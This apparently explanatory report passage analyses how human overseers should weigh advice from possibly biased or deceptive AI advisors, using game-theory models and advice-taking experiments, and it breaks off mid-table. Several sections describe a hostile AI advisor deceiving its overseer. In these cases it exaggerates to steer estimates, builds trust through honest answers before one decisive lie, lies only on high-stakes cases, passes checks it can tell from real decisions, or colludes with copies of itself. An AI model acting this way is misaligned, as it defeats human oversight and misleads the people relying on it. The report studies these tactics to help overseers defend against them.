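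In their model, the advisor may also want the overseer to arrive at the truth. If this advisor expects its advice to be discounted, it has the same reason to exaggerate as a dishonest one, and an overseer who then adopted its figure in full would overshoot.

Liu and Sinchaisri mainly ask what happens when the person may also ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. Suppose the second AI would answer 50. Whenever the overseer consults it, they give it half the total weight, which leaves 0.15 for the advisor. If the overseer always consults it and the advisor can predict its answer, the second opinion gives no protection. The advisor reports 116.7, if the scale allows, and the overseer still ends up at 60. If the overseer consults it half the time, at random, the advisor must choose one figure for both cases. Its best choice is 90, which takes the overseer to 62 without the second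 opinion and to 56 with it.

This hurts the advisor more than it helps the overseer, who has still moved well away from 50 both times. An unpredictable second AI also adds to the advisor's losses, but the overseer benefits from the unpredictability only if it comes from evidence the advisor didn't have. Random noise in the second opinion would make it harder for the advisor to steer the overseer, but it would also make the overseer's estimate less accurate.

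An experiment in the same paper suggests how hard it is to aim advice so that people end up at the right answer. For 69 people making forecasts about city services, Liu and Sinchaisri adjusted one AI's advice so that its error was equal and opposite to the other's. Anyone who averaged the two would have been exactly right. The participants were still off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 with unadjusted advice, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The adjustment did not account for the weight people put on their own first forecasts, which had been about a third in earlier rounds with two AI advisors.

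### Limiting what surprising advice can do

An overseer can also treat large disagreements differently from small ones. It can cap the adjustment, moving 0.61 of the way toward the advice but never more than 15 points. Or it can use a weight that falls with distance, for instance 0.61 for advice up to 20 points away, then shrinking steadily to zero at 60 points. The table compares these rules for the advisor described at the start of this section, whose errors are normally distributed except when it lies.

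| Rule | Error if the advisor never lies | Error with lies of 100 on 2% of reports | Furthest one lie can move the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.61 | 6.2 | 10.7 | No limit |
| Fixed weight of 0.27 | 7.6 | 8.5 | No limit |
| 0.61, capped at 15 points | 6.3 | 6.8 | 15 |
| 0.61, falling to zero at 60 points | 6.4 | 6.5 | 14 |

The last two rules beat any fixed weight by a wide margin, and they add almost no error when the advisor is honest. The falling weight looks slightly better because it ignores crude lies entirely. An advisor that knows the rule and the overseer's first estimate can remove that advantage by placing each lie 30 points from the estimate, where the overseer moves furthest. The error then rises to 6.8, the same as with the cap.

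A cap limits the damage from each lie but not the number of lies. If the advisor pushed the overseer off by 15 points in every report, the error would be 18, and the overseer would do better without the advisor.

The rules also fail when the surprising advice is right. Suppose the overseer estimates 40 faulty references because they missed a corrupted section, while the advisor correctly estimates 100. A fixed weight of 0.61 moves the overseer's estimate to 77, the cap limits it to 55, and the falling weight leaves it at 40.

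The table doesn't show this because its figures are for an overseer who never makes an error that large. If the advisor is always honest and the overseer is the one who is off by an extra 100 on 2% of reports, the fixed weight of 0.61 gives an error of 8.3, the cap 13.6 and the falling weight 15.6. A disagreement of 100 looks the same to the overseer in either case, so the right response depends on whether the advisor or the overseer is more likely to be far off.

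Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, discuss a model in which people who think they are more reliable than others can rationally treat disagreement as evidence against the advisor. They object that the model does not explain why people should think this on topics where nobody has special competence. An overseer with no good reason to think they are more reliable would do better to treat a large disagreement as a reason to check more references before settling on any weight.

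### Cheap talk

So far the overseer has treated the advisor's figure as a measurement. An overseer who knows what the advisor wants can instead consider what to infer from the advisor's choice to report that figure.

Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending a message and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much an advisor can convey this way. In the standard example, the advisor knows exactly what share of the references is faulty, while the overseer knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overseer wants to estimate the true share, the advisor wants the estimate to be 0.05 higher than that, and both know this. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the estimate they want.

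Exact reports can't work here. If the overseer believed them, the advisor would add 0.05. If the overseer subtracted 0.05 to compensate, the advisor would add 0.10, and so on. But coarse reports can work, because an advisor that wants to exaggerate slightly may not want to exaggerate a lot.

Suppose the advisor can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and the overseer takes the midpoint of whichever range the word covers. The advisor will use the words as the overseer expects if, exactly at each boundary, it is indifferent between the two neighbouring words. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk* that this condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. The three lengths must add up to 1, so they are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the boundaries fall at 0.133 and 0.467.

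At a true share of 0.133, for example, the advisor would like an estimate of 0.183. "Low" leads to an estimate of 0.067 and "middle" to one of 0.3, and both are 0.117 away from what it would like. Just below a true share of 0.133, it prefers "low", so it has no reason to lie. A fourth word is impossible because the four intervals would have a total length of at least 1.2, and shares only run from 0 to 1.

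The overseer's expected squared error is 0.016 with this advice and 0.083 without it. The advisor gains nothing from its bias on average, since the overseer's midpoints are right on average, and it loses from the vagueness just as the overseer does. The same arithmetic for other biases gives:

| Advisor's bias | Most messages that can work | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 0 |
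| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

A single weight describes this situation badly. The overseer should accept that the share is in the "high" range and disregard any more exact figure. "Low" is more informative than "high" because it covers about an eighth of all possibilities, while "high" covers more than half. The ranges differ because an advisor that wants high estimates has little reason to say "low" falsely. Advice against the advisor's known interest deserves more weight than advice that serves it.

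All this requires the overseer to know the direction and size of the bias. Even then, a useful code is not guaranteed. If the overseer ignores every message, the advisor has no reason to make its messages informative, and ignoring them remains the right response.

A slightly unreliable channel can help. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) let a small fraction of messages arrive garbled. The overseer reacts less strongly to a low report because it might be an error, so the advisor has less to gain by exaggerating. With a bias of 0.1 and one message in 126 garbled, the expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This improvement is far too small to justify making a channel noisy.

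Cheap talk fails when the decision is yes or no and the advisor wants the same answer regardless of the truth. A checker that aims to get every output approved will always say "approve", so its verdict deserves a weight of zero. It may still be useful for comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one and doesn't care which. The seller can truthfully say which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. An overseer could likewise ask a biased checker which of two outputs is worse. The answer's reliability depends on the checker being indifferent between the two, because even a slight preference for one could decide it.

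Consulting a second advisor can help more. If both advisors dislike some decision, such as rejecting the whole report, the overseer can announce that any disagreement will lead to that decision. Each advisor then has reason to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to. This fails if the two can coordinate on the same lie, which is a serious worry when they are copies of one model.

### Binding one side in advance

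In a cheap-talk model, neither party can commit in advance to how it will behave. An overseer who can commit to a decision rule, such as letting the advisor decide freely within limits, generally does at least as well as one who cannot. Blume and colleagues cite a proof that an overseer who can commit does strictly better in the example above.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of "Bayesian persuasion" instead binds the advisor, which must announce how its reports will depend on the facts and then keep to that rule. This commitment may not protect the overseer. Suppose 30% of an agent's proposed actions are safe, and the overseer approves an action only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The advisor announces that it will label every safe action "safe", along with three in seven of the unsafe ones. A "safe" label is then right exactly half the time, so the overseer approves 60% of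 all actions, half of them unsafe. The overseer knows the rule and reasons correctly, yet is no better off than if they had blocked everything.

In practice, an advisor's promise to follow its announced reporting rule may hold only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2018) defines an advisor's credibility as the probability that it can't secretly alter the report the rule produces.

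### Credibility built up to be spent

Overseers usually don't know an advisor's aims and try to infer them from its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this situation. An advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even one with hostile aims has a reason to be truthful for a while. At some point it may gain more by using that credibility to deceive the overseer.

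For example, suppose an advisor would gain 1 from deceiving the overseer on any of a hundred routine decisions and 50 from deceiving them on one important decision at the end. The overseer always discovers a lie afterwards and never trusts the advisor again. A lie on a routine decision would gain 1 and forfeit the 50, so the advisor tells the truth a hundred times and then lies. The overseer gets a hundred pieces of good advice, which may be worth a lot, but no warning of the final lie.

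A hostile advisor's record of truthful answers misleads because an honest advisor would have produced the same record. Say the overseer begins with a 10% suspicion that the advisor is hostile. If a hostile advisor would lie on 1% of routine decisions, a hundred truthful answers reduce the suspicion to about 4%. But if it would never lie on those decisions, the suspicion should stay at 10% however many truthful answers it gives. The record still shows that the advisor is competent, which makes its eventual lie harder to catch.

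The advisor waits until the important decision to lie because that decision is worth far more to it than any single routine one. The overseer can partly counter this by splitting the important decision into parts and having a different advisor check each. Each lie may then gain an advisor too little to justify losing its future influence. This protection weakens near the end of the relationship, when the advisor has little future influence left to lose. An AI advisor that expects its developer to replace it soon could be in that position.

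Concern for reputation can also lead an honest advisor to hold back a true recommendation because it looks self-serving. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders withheld potentially profitable advice to protect their credibility.

### How much deception is too much

For a yes-or-no verdict, we can easily calculate how often an advisor can lie before the overseer should stop deferring to it. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time when it's honest and always wrong when it lies. If it lies in a share d of cases, its accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − d). An overseer who is right 75% of the time matches that accuracy when d is about 0.21. If the advisor lies more often than that, the overseer should keep their own verdict whenever the two disagree. This assumes that the overseer's errors are independent of the advisor's.

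The 21% tolerance applies to the type of case the overseer is deciding, and the advisor's overall record may be a poor guide to how often it lies in cases of that type. If one case in a hundred has high stakes and the advisor lies in half of those and nowhere else, its overall accuracy drops from 95% to 94.5%, too little for anyone to notice. But its accuracy on the high-stakes cases is 47.5%, far below the human's. The overseer should defer to it only on routine cases.

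The direction of an advisor's lies also matters. An advisor that wants actions approved will call unsafe actions safe but has no reason to call safe actions unsafe. Suppose half of all actions are unsafe and the advisor lies about 40% of those. If it says "safe" and the human's own reading is "unsafe", the action has a 58% chance of being unsafe, so the human should overrule the advisor. If it says "unsafe" and the human's reading is "safe", that chance is 79%, so the human should defer to the advisor. The overseer should therefore give this advisor's approvals a low weight and its warnings a high one. The human should trust their own reading over the advisor's approvals once it lies about more than 28% of unsafe actions, which is only 14% of all actions.

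These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If approving an unsafe action does ten times the harm of blocking a safe one, even a perfectly honest advisor's "safe" shouldn't override the human's "unsafe", because the action still has about a 14% chance of being unsafe.

The overseer has to check an advisor's verdicts on the cases that matter to find out which side of the break-even point it is on. An advisor that was right no more than 75% of the time would have at most a 4% chance of getting 11 random checks in a row right, so 11 correct verdicts are fairly good evidence that an advisor is more accurate than that. An honest advisor with 95% accuracy would get all 11 right only 57% of the time, so the overseer shouldn't reject an advisor for one wrong verdict. The checks are informative only if the advisor can't tell them from real decisions, because otherwise it can pass every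 check and still lie when the decision is real.

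## Laboratory experiments on how much people move toward advice

An honest advisor who is as accurate as the overseer deserves about half the weight, and a more accurate one deserves more. Psychologists have measured the weights people actually use, mostly with honest advisors and questions with known answers.

In a meta-analysis of 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice on average. How the advisor was described made the clearest difference. People moved 48% of the way toward advice from advisors described as good, 37% for those described neutrally, and 32% for those described as poor. Age, gender and how individualistic a country is made no detectable difference.

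People treated an unknown advisor much like a bad one. The meta-analysis treats 37% and 32% as equivalent, although one of its statistical models shows a small difference. The 48% figure may be too high. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished lowers it to 41%, though the usual test for missing studies showed no clear sign of them in that group.

How far people moved toward advice also depended on the type of question. When they knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. Judging whether an agent's plan is risky is probably more like forecasting a stock.

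These averages alone don't prove that people discount advice too much, because only about a third of the results in the meta-analysis could be matched to the accuracy of the advice.

### What an average weight hides

Soll and Larrick argued in *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009) that the familiar average shift of about 30% toward advice mixes two behaviours, ignoring the advice on many questions and going roughly halfway on many others. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found three clusters of weights in each, corresponding to declining the advice, adopting it and compromising.

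*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Its "dual-hurdle" model estimates a weight only for the judgments in which a person compromises. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a lot, and in some, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

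The same average weight can produce very different accuracy, depending on the mix. Suppose the overseer's and advisor's errors are unrelated and each have a spread of 10. All three patterns below have a mean weight of 0.3.

| Behaviour | Final error |
|---|---|
| Move 30% of the way every time | 7.6 |
| Go halfway on six questions in ten, decline on four | 8.4 |
| Adopt on three questions in ten, decline on seven | 10 |

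The last pattern loses the whole benefit of combining two estimates, unless the person can tell which of the two is better. The patterns also need different remedies. Someone who always moves 30% of the way needs to move further, while someone who moves halfway on six questions and ignores the advice on the other four needs to start using it on those four.

In one of the studies that Himmelstein reanalysed, people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

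### Measuring the shortfall trial by trial

To find out how far people fall short, an experimenter needs to know the best weight for a particular person, advisor and question. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, designed an experiment that provides one. It had 89 participants, and each trial went like this:

1. A cloud of dots appears for half a second. Some of the dots drift in one direction and the rest appear and disappear at random.
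2. The participant marks the direction and states how likely their answer is to be close enough to count as accurate. A random guess would succeed 11% of the time.
3. An artificial advisor's answer and confidence appear next to the participant's own.
4. The participant gives a final answer and then sees the true direction.

Each participant worked with seven advisors, for 54 trials per advisor. The computer built every advisor from that participant's record. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Two others matched the participant's accuracy, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other was 20 points less confident. Two more differed in resolution, so that one's confidence tracked its accuracy closely and the other's was unrelated to it. The last matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and resolution.

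The benchmark came from a Bayesian model. For each trial, the model calculated the most probable direction from the participant's and advisor's answers, their confidence ratings and any earlier feedback about either of them. The position of that direction between the two answers gives the best weight for the trial.

This is a demanding standard because the researchers had trained the model on thousands of simulated agents. It therefore started with a good estimate of how such agents' errors and confidence are related, which participants had to learn during the experiment. The standard also doesn't account for the mental effort of weighing everything on every trial, so part of the shortfall is probably unavoidable.

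In Experiment 1, 46 people learned about the advisors only from the feedback. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. They gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36, even though the advisors were on average as accurate as the participants. The table shows how many percentage points their final accuracy fell below the benchmark, along with the results of Experiment 2, in which people received more information.

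| Advisor | Shortfall in Experiment 1 | Shortfall in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| High resolution | 8 | 6 |
| Copy of the participant | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | Not significant |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) | Not significant |
| No resolution | 0 (not significant) | Not significant |

In Experiment 1, the shortfall averaged just under 5 points across the seven advisors, so people got about two thirds of the possible gain. They achieved complementarity with advisors about as accurate as themselves, and the less accurate advisor did not lower their accuracy.

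The more accurate advisor helped people most, raising their accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points less accurate than the advisor. Copying its answer every time would have closed that gap, and combining its answer with their own, as the benchmark did, would have added another 6 points.

People gave more accurate advisors more weight, but the increase was too small. In the fitted models, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised an advisor's weight by about 0.06, compared with about 0.17 under the benchmark. An advisor that was 20 points more confident on average, but no more accurate, also gained about 0.06.

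Confidence on a particular trial is more useful, because it can show which answers to trust. People moved further when the advisor was unusually sure, but again not far enough. They responded to changes in their own confidence almost as much as the benchmark did, but the gap was about seven times as large for the advisor's confidence. They also adjusted too little for whether an advisor's confidence was informative, and afterwards they rated the resolution of the best and worst advisors about the same.

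### Telling people how good everyone is

Perhaps people used the wrong weights because they didn't know how good the advisors were. Experiment 2 tested this with 43 new participants. Before each advisor's block of trials, participants saw a screen showing their own average accuracy and confidence alongside the advisor's. It also had graphs of how well their own confidence and the advisor's separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers explained how to read the screen but didn't tell participants how to use the information.

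The results hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and the mean weight was 0.35. People still finished 4 points below the more accurate advisor. Overall, the information had no detectable effect on how close their weights came to the best ones, though they responded somewhat better to differences in confidence. The gain from the high-resolution advisor was 15 points, compared with 11 in Experiment 1, so the graphs may have helped a little, but small differences are hard to interpret because different people took part in the two experiments.

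Zonca and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two errors. One is egocentric discounting, which usually leads people to give advice too little weight. The other is what they call a "global-to-local" deficit, in which people know an advisor is generally good but don't apply that knowledge enough in each decision. Raising the weight everyone gives to advice by the same amount would correct only the first error. It would help people with a good advisor but lead them to give a poor one too much weight.

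The "global-to-local" label describes the pattern without explaining it. People may be unable to use an average to decide a particular case, or they may not find the effort worthwhile, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Participants differed widely in how much they gained from advice. The third whose weights were closest to the benchmark gained 13 points on average. The third furthest from it gained 0 to 2 points with most advisors and lost 4 with the less accurate one. People whose confidence had better resolution also tended to weight advice better, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy at the task. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people to judge their own certainty would improve their use of advice.

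### Learning how accurate an advisor is

People learn from feedback on outcomes which advisors are better, but they underestimate the differences. After 54 trials in Experiment 1, participants rated the more accurate advisor 10 points above themselves and the less accurate one 6 points below, while the true gaps were about 20 points.

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from human experts, algorithms, and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but didn't use their advice more. When the researchers gave accuracy figures, people used advice from every source more, and they used the more accurate sources most. An organisation that wants people to use a good advisor should therefore publish that advisor's accuracy, although Experiment 2 suggests that people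 will still give the advice too little weight.

Even without figures or feedback, people can sometimes spot bad advice because it is implausible. They can also learn the task from an advisor. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate distances between European capitals. One group saw estimates from the same earlier participant throughout, another saw a different person's estimate each time, and a control group saw none. Over three experiments, receiving advice improved the estimates people made on later questions before seeing advice on them, especially when the advisor was accurate.

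The weight doesn't measure this benefit of advice. The same effect may also weaken oversight. If overseers pick up an advisor's way of judging, they may pick up its mistakes too, and their first judgments become a less independent check on the advisor.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Overseers often never learn whether a judgment was right. What they can see is how often the advisor agrees with them. On yes-or-no questions with unrelated errors, agreement does carry information about accuracy. If the overseer is right 71% of the time and the advisor is right with probability a, they agree with probability

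0.71a + 0.29(1 − a) = 0.29 + 0.42a

An advisor that is right 80% of the time agrees with this overseer on 62.6% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees on 54.2%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy changes agreement by only about 8 points. Agreement is less informative about an advisor's accuracy when the overseer is less accurate and therefore needs advice more. The difference in agreement would be less than 4 points for an overseer who is right 59% of the time, and zero for one who is guessing.

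The difference in agreement also varies by chance, typically by about 9 points after 60 questions with each advisor. The overseer would need around 270 questions with each advisor before a true difference of 8 points was twice as large as the typical chance variation.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether people rely on agreement anyway. In nine experiments with 360 people, participants got to know two advisors and then chose which to consult. The two tasks were judging which of two boxes held more dots and dating historical events. The table shows how often people picked the first-named advisor.

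| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures from 45% to 54% are indistinguishable from an even split. Without feedback, people favoured advisors who agreed with them more. When they had to choose between accuracy and agreement, some consistently picked the accurate advisor and others the one who agreed with them more, with no overall preference. Feedback led most people to choose the accurate advisor.

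These experiments measured which advisor people chose to hear, and that choice may not reflect how much weight they then gave the advice. Jaquiery and Yeung cite earlier work from their laboratory in which people were also more influenced by advisors who agreed with them, particularly when they received no feedback.

Agreement no longer indicates accuracy when the advisor and overseer make the same errors or when the advisor tailors its answer to the overseer. In the dots experiment, the agreeable advisor endorsed the participant's first answer 80% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. This advisor was right only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the accurate advisor, but anyone judging by agreement would have ranked the agreeable advisor higher.

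### Several AI advisors at once

An overseer can also consult several AI systems and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. The participants judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

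Three advisors gave better results than one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (68% versus 64%), but not clearly on the reoffending task. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table shows how people with three advisors responded when their first answer differed from the majority's. The hit rate is how often they followed the majority when it was right, and the false alarm rate is how often they followed it when it was wrong.

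| Task and panel | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, two against one | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more willing to accept advice, but barely affected their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Advice discrimination, the measure of that ability, was close to zero in most rows. The unanimous rows are also noisy, because people varied widely in how often they kept a right answer when a unanimous panel disagreed.

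Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance, and the 79% is striking, but following a unanimous panel more often than a divided one isn't necessarily a mistake. On the income task, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 51% when it was split. How far unanimity should move someone depends on how much the advisors' errors overlap.

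Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they all agree on 37% of yes-or-no questions, and when they do they are right 93% of the time. If they are identical copies, they agree on every question and are right 70% of the time. If they behave as copies on half the questions and independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right 76% of the time. The more often they behave as copies, the more often they all agree, but the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. An overseer who sees only the three answers can't easily tell how often the AIs are behaving as copies.

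The advisors in this experiment were decision trees from a single "random forest", a method that trains many simple models on random samples of the same data. Each came with its own explanation, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they looked like separate advisors even though they had learned from the same 500 cases. Their shared training may partly explain why five advisors did no better than three, though participants also said they found disagreement confusing. When the five split three to two, advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

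### Human and algorithmic advisors

Researchers have argued for a decade about whether people trust algorithms too little. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes the two papers behind the argument. An influential 2015 paper found "algorithm aversion", meaning that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. A 2019 paper found "algorithm appreciation", meaning that people preferred advice from an AI.

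It also describes a meta-analysis that tried to reconcile them using 163 studies. According to the meta-analysis, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel the decision needs personal treatment. When either condition fails, they prefer the human.

In newer experiments on estimates, people mostly show algorithm appreciation. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, set up conditions that should produce aversion, including feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. In two preregistered studies, everyone received identical advice with different labels. People discounted the advice less when they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it. Labelling it as the joint work of a human and an algorithm did not reduce discounting any further than labelling it as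 the work of an algorithm alone.

Consumer research points the other way. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it themselves, but showed no preference when they were only evaluating it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Overseers make decisions that usually don't affect them personally, so neither body of work settles whether they would favour human or AI advice.

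People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to how they use advice. In two geopolitical forecasting experiments, *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) found that people tended to choose an advisor combining human and algorithmic input when they could. But their choice of source didn't affect how they revised their forecasts, and having the combined option didn't improve accuracy.

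Algorithm appreciation is compatible with egocentric discounting, because people may give an algorithm's advice more weight than another person's while giving their own judgment more weight than either. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that their advisors were artificial but gave the advice a weight of only about 0.36.

### Why people favour their own judgment

Participants in Experiment 1 did not, on average, think they were better than their advisors, which would have been the most obvious explanation for discounting the advice. They estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisors' at 56%. Both estimates were about ten points too high, but a person who believed them had no reason to favour either judgement. Participants in Experiment 2 saw the real figures and discounted the advice just as much. The more overconfident half of participants gave advice less weight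 than the other half, but only by about 0.03.

Caution about an unknown advisor can explain why people in the meta-analysis treated neutral advisors much like poor ones, but not why people keep discounting an advisor's advice after they have seen its accuracy and had feedback on every trial.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the evidence for their own opinion but not for someone else's. Participants who saw moving dots for half a second had few arguments to recall, yet they still discounted advice. This is evidence against a version of his theory based on remembered reasons. A broader version, based on unequal access to the evidence, is still consistent with the result, because participants had seen the dots themselves but got only a line on a screen and a number from the advisor. It would also explain why they used their own confidence so much better than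 the advisor's.

Another possibility is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust too little. This fits both the low average weight people give to advice and their weak response to an advisor's quality. It fits less well with people who either reject advice or adopt it fully, since anchoring predicts that they would move partway toward it.

Effort may matter too. Himmelstein treats declining or adopting advice as a low-effort decision and compromising as a high-effort one, which could explain why people don't fine-tune how much weight they give advice. But adopting the more accurate advisor's answer takes little more effort than repeating one's own, and it would have earned participants more money, so laziness alone doesn't explain why they favoured their own answers.

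Charging for advice might make people take it more seriously. In the forecasting experiments, people who had to pay asked for advice more selectively and gained more accuracy when they asked. They may have used the advice better, or just asked when they needed it most.

Discounting could also be a habit that protects people from deceptive advisors. Such a habit would persist even when the advisor is harmless, so these results are consistent with this explanation. They don't test it, because none of the advisors in Zonca and colleagues' experiments had anything to gain by misleading people.

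There is strong evidence that mistaken beliefs about accuracy aren't the main cause. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the broader version of Yaniv's theory, anchoring, and a protective habit, and more than one could contribute. A rule that combines the two answers with good weights would avoid the problem whichever explanation is right.

### What estimation games can't show about oversight

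Most of these experiments give people an advisor's answer to compare with their own, but no evidence for it. An AI checker can also provide evidence the overseer can check, such as the passage that contradicts a claim or the line of code that fails. If the evidence holds up, the overseer should accept the advice fully, even if the advisor has a mediocre record. We can't infer much about how well someone would judge and act on such evidence from the low weight they give advice in a dots task.

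The games also make it unusually easy to learn how good an advisor is. Participants in the Zonca experiments saw the right answer within seconds, and their advisors stayed equally good throughout a block. An overseer may not find out for months, if ever, that an approval was wrong, and by then the developer may have replaced the advisor with a new version. People who weighted advice poorly in the experiments probably wouldn't do better as overseers, but the direction of their mistakes could change. Without feedback, they might ignore a good advisor or come to trust one that usually agrees with them.

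Another difference is that the artificial advisors in the dots task made errors independently of the participant, so combining their answers with the participant's could improve on both. In oversight, the human and the AI may make some of the same mistakes, in which case combining their answers would help less.

Finally, errors were common in these games. Participants and advisors in the dots task were wrong more than half the time, so people were constantly reminded that either could be mistaken. An overseer may approve hundreds of sound outputs before seeing a harmful one, and we can't tell from an average weight over 54 trials whether they would still be paying attention by then.

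## Laboratory experiments on stated confidence

Participants in the seven-advisor experiment adjusted far too little to their advisors' stated confidence, but pairs of people who can talk to each other sometimes use confidence very well.

### Two people comparing confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs of people on a visual task:

1. Two displays flash up one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Both contain six striped patches, and in one display a single patch has slightly higher contrast than the rest.
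2. Each person privately chooses the display that they think had the odd patch.
3. The two compare choices. If they disagree, they talk until they settle on one.
4. Both learn the right answer.

The researchers measured how steeply each person's choices changed as the contrast difference grew. A steeper slope, s, means the person can detect smaller differences. The researchers compared the pair's slope with the predictions of four models, which differ in what two people can communicate to each other. The last two columns give the predictions for two example pairs.

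| What the pair shares | Predicted joint slope | Slopes of 1 and 0.8 | Slopes of 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Choices, plus knowledge of who is usually better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| The visual impression and its reliability | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

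The confidence model fitted best. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* uses the same model, in which the contrast difference each person perceives is divided by the spread of their own noise. The pair bases its decision on the sum of these two values, which have opposite signs if the two people favour different displays. The signals add up to s₁ + s₂, but the noise grows only by a factor of √2 because the two sources partly cancel.

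This division also explains why unequal pairs do badly. If two people are equally confident in opposite answers, the model treats them as tied, even though the one with sharper eyesight is more likely to be right, so the weaker member gets too much influence. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker slope is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar slopes outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. Those pairs did no better than their better members, and most did worse when the weaker slope was less than about 40% of the stronger one.

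Two more experiments tested the effects of talking and feedback separately. Pairs who could talk did better than their better member even when they never learned the right answers, while pairs who learned the right answers but could exchange only their choices did not. This is encouraging for oversight, where feedback is often missing, but the gain depends on both people having a fair sense of when they are right.

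Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, replicated the gain from pairing people without any interaction between them. *Does interaction matter?* describes the rule behind that result as always taking the answer given with more confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that people in Koriat's studies kept relying on confidence even on questions where it was misleading, so the pair did worse than one person alone.

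The same paper describes "confidence matching", in which partners bring their confidence levels into line with each other. This is sensible if they are equally accurate, but otherwise it hides the difference in their accuracy.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an overseer who is right about 75% of sentences can choose between two AI checkers. The first is right about 80% and always states 80% confidence, so the overseer can do no better than accept every verdict.

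The second checker is right on only 76% of the sentences. It states 95% confidence on half of them and 57% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its stated confidence. The overseer can accept its verdicts on the first half and judge the second half without its help. Overall accuracy is then 85%, provided the overseer is still right on 75% of the sentences in the second half.

Both checkers are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has any resolution, and it is the better partner despite being less accurate. Li and Steyvers (2025) derive a general formula for this trade-off in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The team uses the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence implies a higher chance of being right than the human's, and the human's answer otherwise. For a human with a 75% chance of being right on every case, the formula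 gives the team accuracies below. AUROC measures resolution, with 0.5 meaning none.

| AI's accuracy alone | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.6 | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
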